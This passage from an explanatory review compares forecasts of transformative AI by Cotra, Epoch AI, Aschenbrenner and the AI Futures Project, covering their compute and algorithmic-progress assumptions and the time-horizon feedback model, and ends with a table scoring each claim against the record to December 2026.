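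The result of this calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. The compute exponent is only 0.155, so if a judge needs ten times as much text, the required compute rises almost three-million-fold. The people polled put the slowdown factor between 10 and 290 with 70 percent confidence, a range that corresponds to more than nine orders of magnitude in required compute. Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective of the parameters. Using Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected scaling law instead of the original lowers the required compute by a factor of more than 100.

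The test may also measure the wrong thing. A model can do useful research in a style that any reader would recognize as a machine's, so imitation isn't necessary. Epoch AI accepts this and treats the result as an upper bound. But imitation may not be sufficient either, because a human judge can't always tell whether a convincing paper's results are true. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the formula describes web text rather than scientific writing. The formula extends the scaling law to losses far below any that Hoffmann and colleagues measured, where errors in the estimated floor are larger than the quantity of interest.

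The method gives an upper bound, so Epoch AI shifted the distribution downwards. It multiplied each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. In the example, this reduces 10³⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10³¹. At the model's central growth rates, effective compute rises about eightfold a year, so the adjustment brings the date forward by roughly three years. Epoch AI also reduced the probability of requirements below about 10²⁵ FLOP, since models trained with that much compute already existed and hadn't transformed anything.

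An Epoch AI extrapolation gave a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100. Epoch AI did not present these figures as its researchers' overall view.

Its inputs have been fairly accurate. It forecast that spending on the largest runs would grow 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year, and Heffernan's figures imply about 2.9-fold. For algorithms, the researchers started from 2.5-fold a year in computer vision and multiplied the logarithmic growth rate by a factor for transfer to other fields. That factor's median is about two-thirds in the published specification, which lowers the rate to 1.8-fold a year. Like Cotra, they adjusted evidence from image recognition in the wrong direction.

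The median date of 2029 can't be checked yet. It is much earlier than Cotra's mainly because the model assumes faster spending growth and a lower end point. Keeping the measured growth rates but dropping the 5/7 adjustment would move the date to the early 2030s.

### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

In his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner counted orders of magnitude of progress and looked at what the same amount of progress had achieved before, rather than estimating a compute requirement. He counted about half an order of magnitude a year from training compute and another half from algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues cite the essay for combining such factors into a single growth rate, and their own estimate of tenfold a year matches his.

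Aschenbrenner added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means getting more from an existing model by, for example, letting it reason in writing, giving it tools, or training it to work as an agent. He didn't give unhobbling a growth rate, but he expected it to turn chatbots into something more like remote colleagues.

The essay compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschool child and GPT-4, from 2023, to a bright high-school student. It argued that a similar number of orders of magnitude by the end of 2027 should bring another jump of similar size. It predicted that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 they could do the work of an AI researcher.

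That last step assumes that equal multiples of effective compute bring equal gains in ability. The capability index partly supports this, since scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. But school ages aren't evenly spaced measures of ability, and the index can't show how many points separate a good student from a working researcher. Aschenbrenner was extrapolating from one earlier jump, and he chose the labels for both ends of that jump himself.

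His estimate for training compute now looks too high. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives about 1.6 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶, and outside guesses for its largest reach about 3 × 10²⁶. The shortfall arose because laboratories didn't devote most of their chips to a single run, not because they lacked hardware. The essay projected training clusters equivalent to a million H100s by about 2026, and OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million across all its chips by the end of 2025.

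The essay's best prediction was that unhobbling would be important. OpenAI released its first reasoning models three months later, and they scored much higher than earlier models with almost no change in pretraining loss. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that GPT-5 probably didn't use a substantially better pretrained model either, and that this suggested OpenAI saw better returns from reinforcement learning.

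According to most of the recent estimates, algorithms also improved by more than half an order of magnitude a year, which made up for the shortfall in compute. The forecast total matches partly because researchers attribute to algorithms any progress that compute doesn't explain, so it can look right even when the forecaster divides it badly between compute and algorithms.

Models have met the milestone for 2025 and 2026 on many well-defined tasks. Genewein and colleagues report that AI produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Few college graduates could do either. But when Epoch AI tested models on its own research work, none reached the standard it expects of employees, so models match graduates more on separate tasks than in a whole job. Whether they meet the 2027 milestone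 will also depend on which of these is measured.

### The AI Futures Project's model

Cotra and Aschenbrenner both treated algorithmic progress as a trend that continues regardless of what AI can do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", replaced that trend with a feedback loop in a model it published in December 2025. In the model, effective compute determines the length of the programming tasks AI can complete. As AI completes longer tasks, it can do more of the laboratories' coding, which speeds up research and raises algorithmic efficiency, and this increases effective compute again. The loop slows because experiments need compute that automated coding can't supply, and because further improvements get harder to find.

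The first major milestone is an "automated coder", an AI system that could replace a leading laboratory's entire programming staff at a reasonable cost. The forecast's end point is a time horizon. According to the Astral Codex Ten retrospective, the group guessed that AI would begin serious self-improvement at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months.

A simplified calculation shows how feedback changes the forecast date. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, so reaching 160 hours, a working month, would take five more doublings. At the time, one of the model's creators used a central estimate of 5.5 months per doubling.

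| Assumption | Time for five doublings | Time for unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 5.5 months | 27.5 months | never complete |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 22.5 months | 55 months |

In the second case, time horizon would become infinite in under five years. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, and note that frictions in real systems usually slow it long before it reaches that point. The two assumptions are hard to tell apart for the first few doublings, so a forecaster has to look for direct evidence that AI is speeding up research.

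In December 2025, the same forecaster estimated that AI was making algorithmic research only about 1.1 times as fast. Earlier that year, Redwood Research had extrapolated from a constant doubling time of 170 days that AI would complete one-month tasks with 80 percent reliability around 2029.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. Everyone who worked on the revision now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or laboratories deliberately slow development. Before the revision, even the forecaster who expected it soonest put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50 percent. They now also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

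Their main evidence was an estimate that AI already speeds up research at one laboratory. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much such an estimate can change a forecast. If AI assistance had raised the pace of progress from 1.1 to 1.7 times normal, a doubling that took 5.5 months would take 3.6, and five doublings would take 18 months instead of 27. The speedup should also grow as AI improves, so the full forecasting model shortens the timeline by more than this.

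The revision therefore depends on how much AI has contributed to the recent acceleration. If most of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning or additional compute for experiments, as critics of METR's assessment argue, a model that treats it as feedback from AI will predict dates that are too early.

The end point matters less here than in Cotra's model. Going from a two-week to a three-month horizon takes between two and three doublings, or about 15 months at 5.5 months each. But METR's original tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long, so observers may not know when an AI model has reached them. The horizon rose much faster from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 than the forecasting model assumed, but the measurement for Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain.

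### Scoring the forecasts

AI forecasts made with several different methods have moved earlier, which Sarma and colleagues consider a stronger signal than a change in any one method's forecast. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. Cotra's forecast of 2052 therefore looks fairly typical for its time. The same survey gave a date of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years after machines would seem to be capable of it. Anyone scoring these forecasts in the 2030s will have to decide which kind of event each one was about.

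The table lists each claim separately. "Right as reasoned" means the claim was close to what happened and the forecaster's explanation for it was also correct. The algorithmic efficiency figures are the least certain because they depend on how much compute laboratories actually used.

| Forecast | Input or projection | Record to December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 | about 4 to 8 × 10¹⁷ | Right as reasoned |
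| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion for the largest run in 2025 | about $480 million for 10²⁶ FLOP | Within about a factor of two |
| Cotra, 2020 | Spending grows 1.4-fold a year after 2025 | no slowdown yet | Too slow so far |
| Cotra, 2020 | Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | about 3-fold, possibly much more | Wrong, and the main cause of the late date |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI by 2052 (median) | not yet | Cannot be scored, but most forecasters now expect it earlier |
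| Epoch AI, 2023 | Spending grows 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year | about 2.9-fold | Right as reasoned |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Algorithms improve about 1.8-fold a year | about 3-fold, possibly much more | Too slow |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Transformative AI by 2029 (median) | not yet | Cannot be scored |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Training compute grows 3.2-fold a year | roughly 1.7- to 2.4-fold at Anthropic | Probably too fast |
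| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Effective compute grows tenfold a year | about tenfold or faster | Errors in compute and algorithms cancelled |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Better use of existing models brings large gains | reasoning models and agents | Right as reasoned |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Models outpace many graduates by 2025 or 2026 | yes on many tasks, not on whole jobs | Partly right |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI does an AI researcher's work by 2027 | not yet | Cannot be scored |
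| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Time horizon doubles every 5.5 months | faster in early 2026, then beyond reliable measurement | Unclear |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027 | not yet | Cannot be scored |
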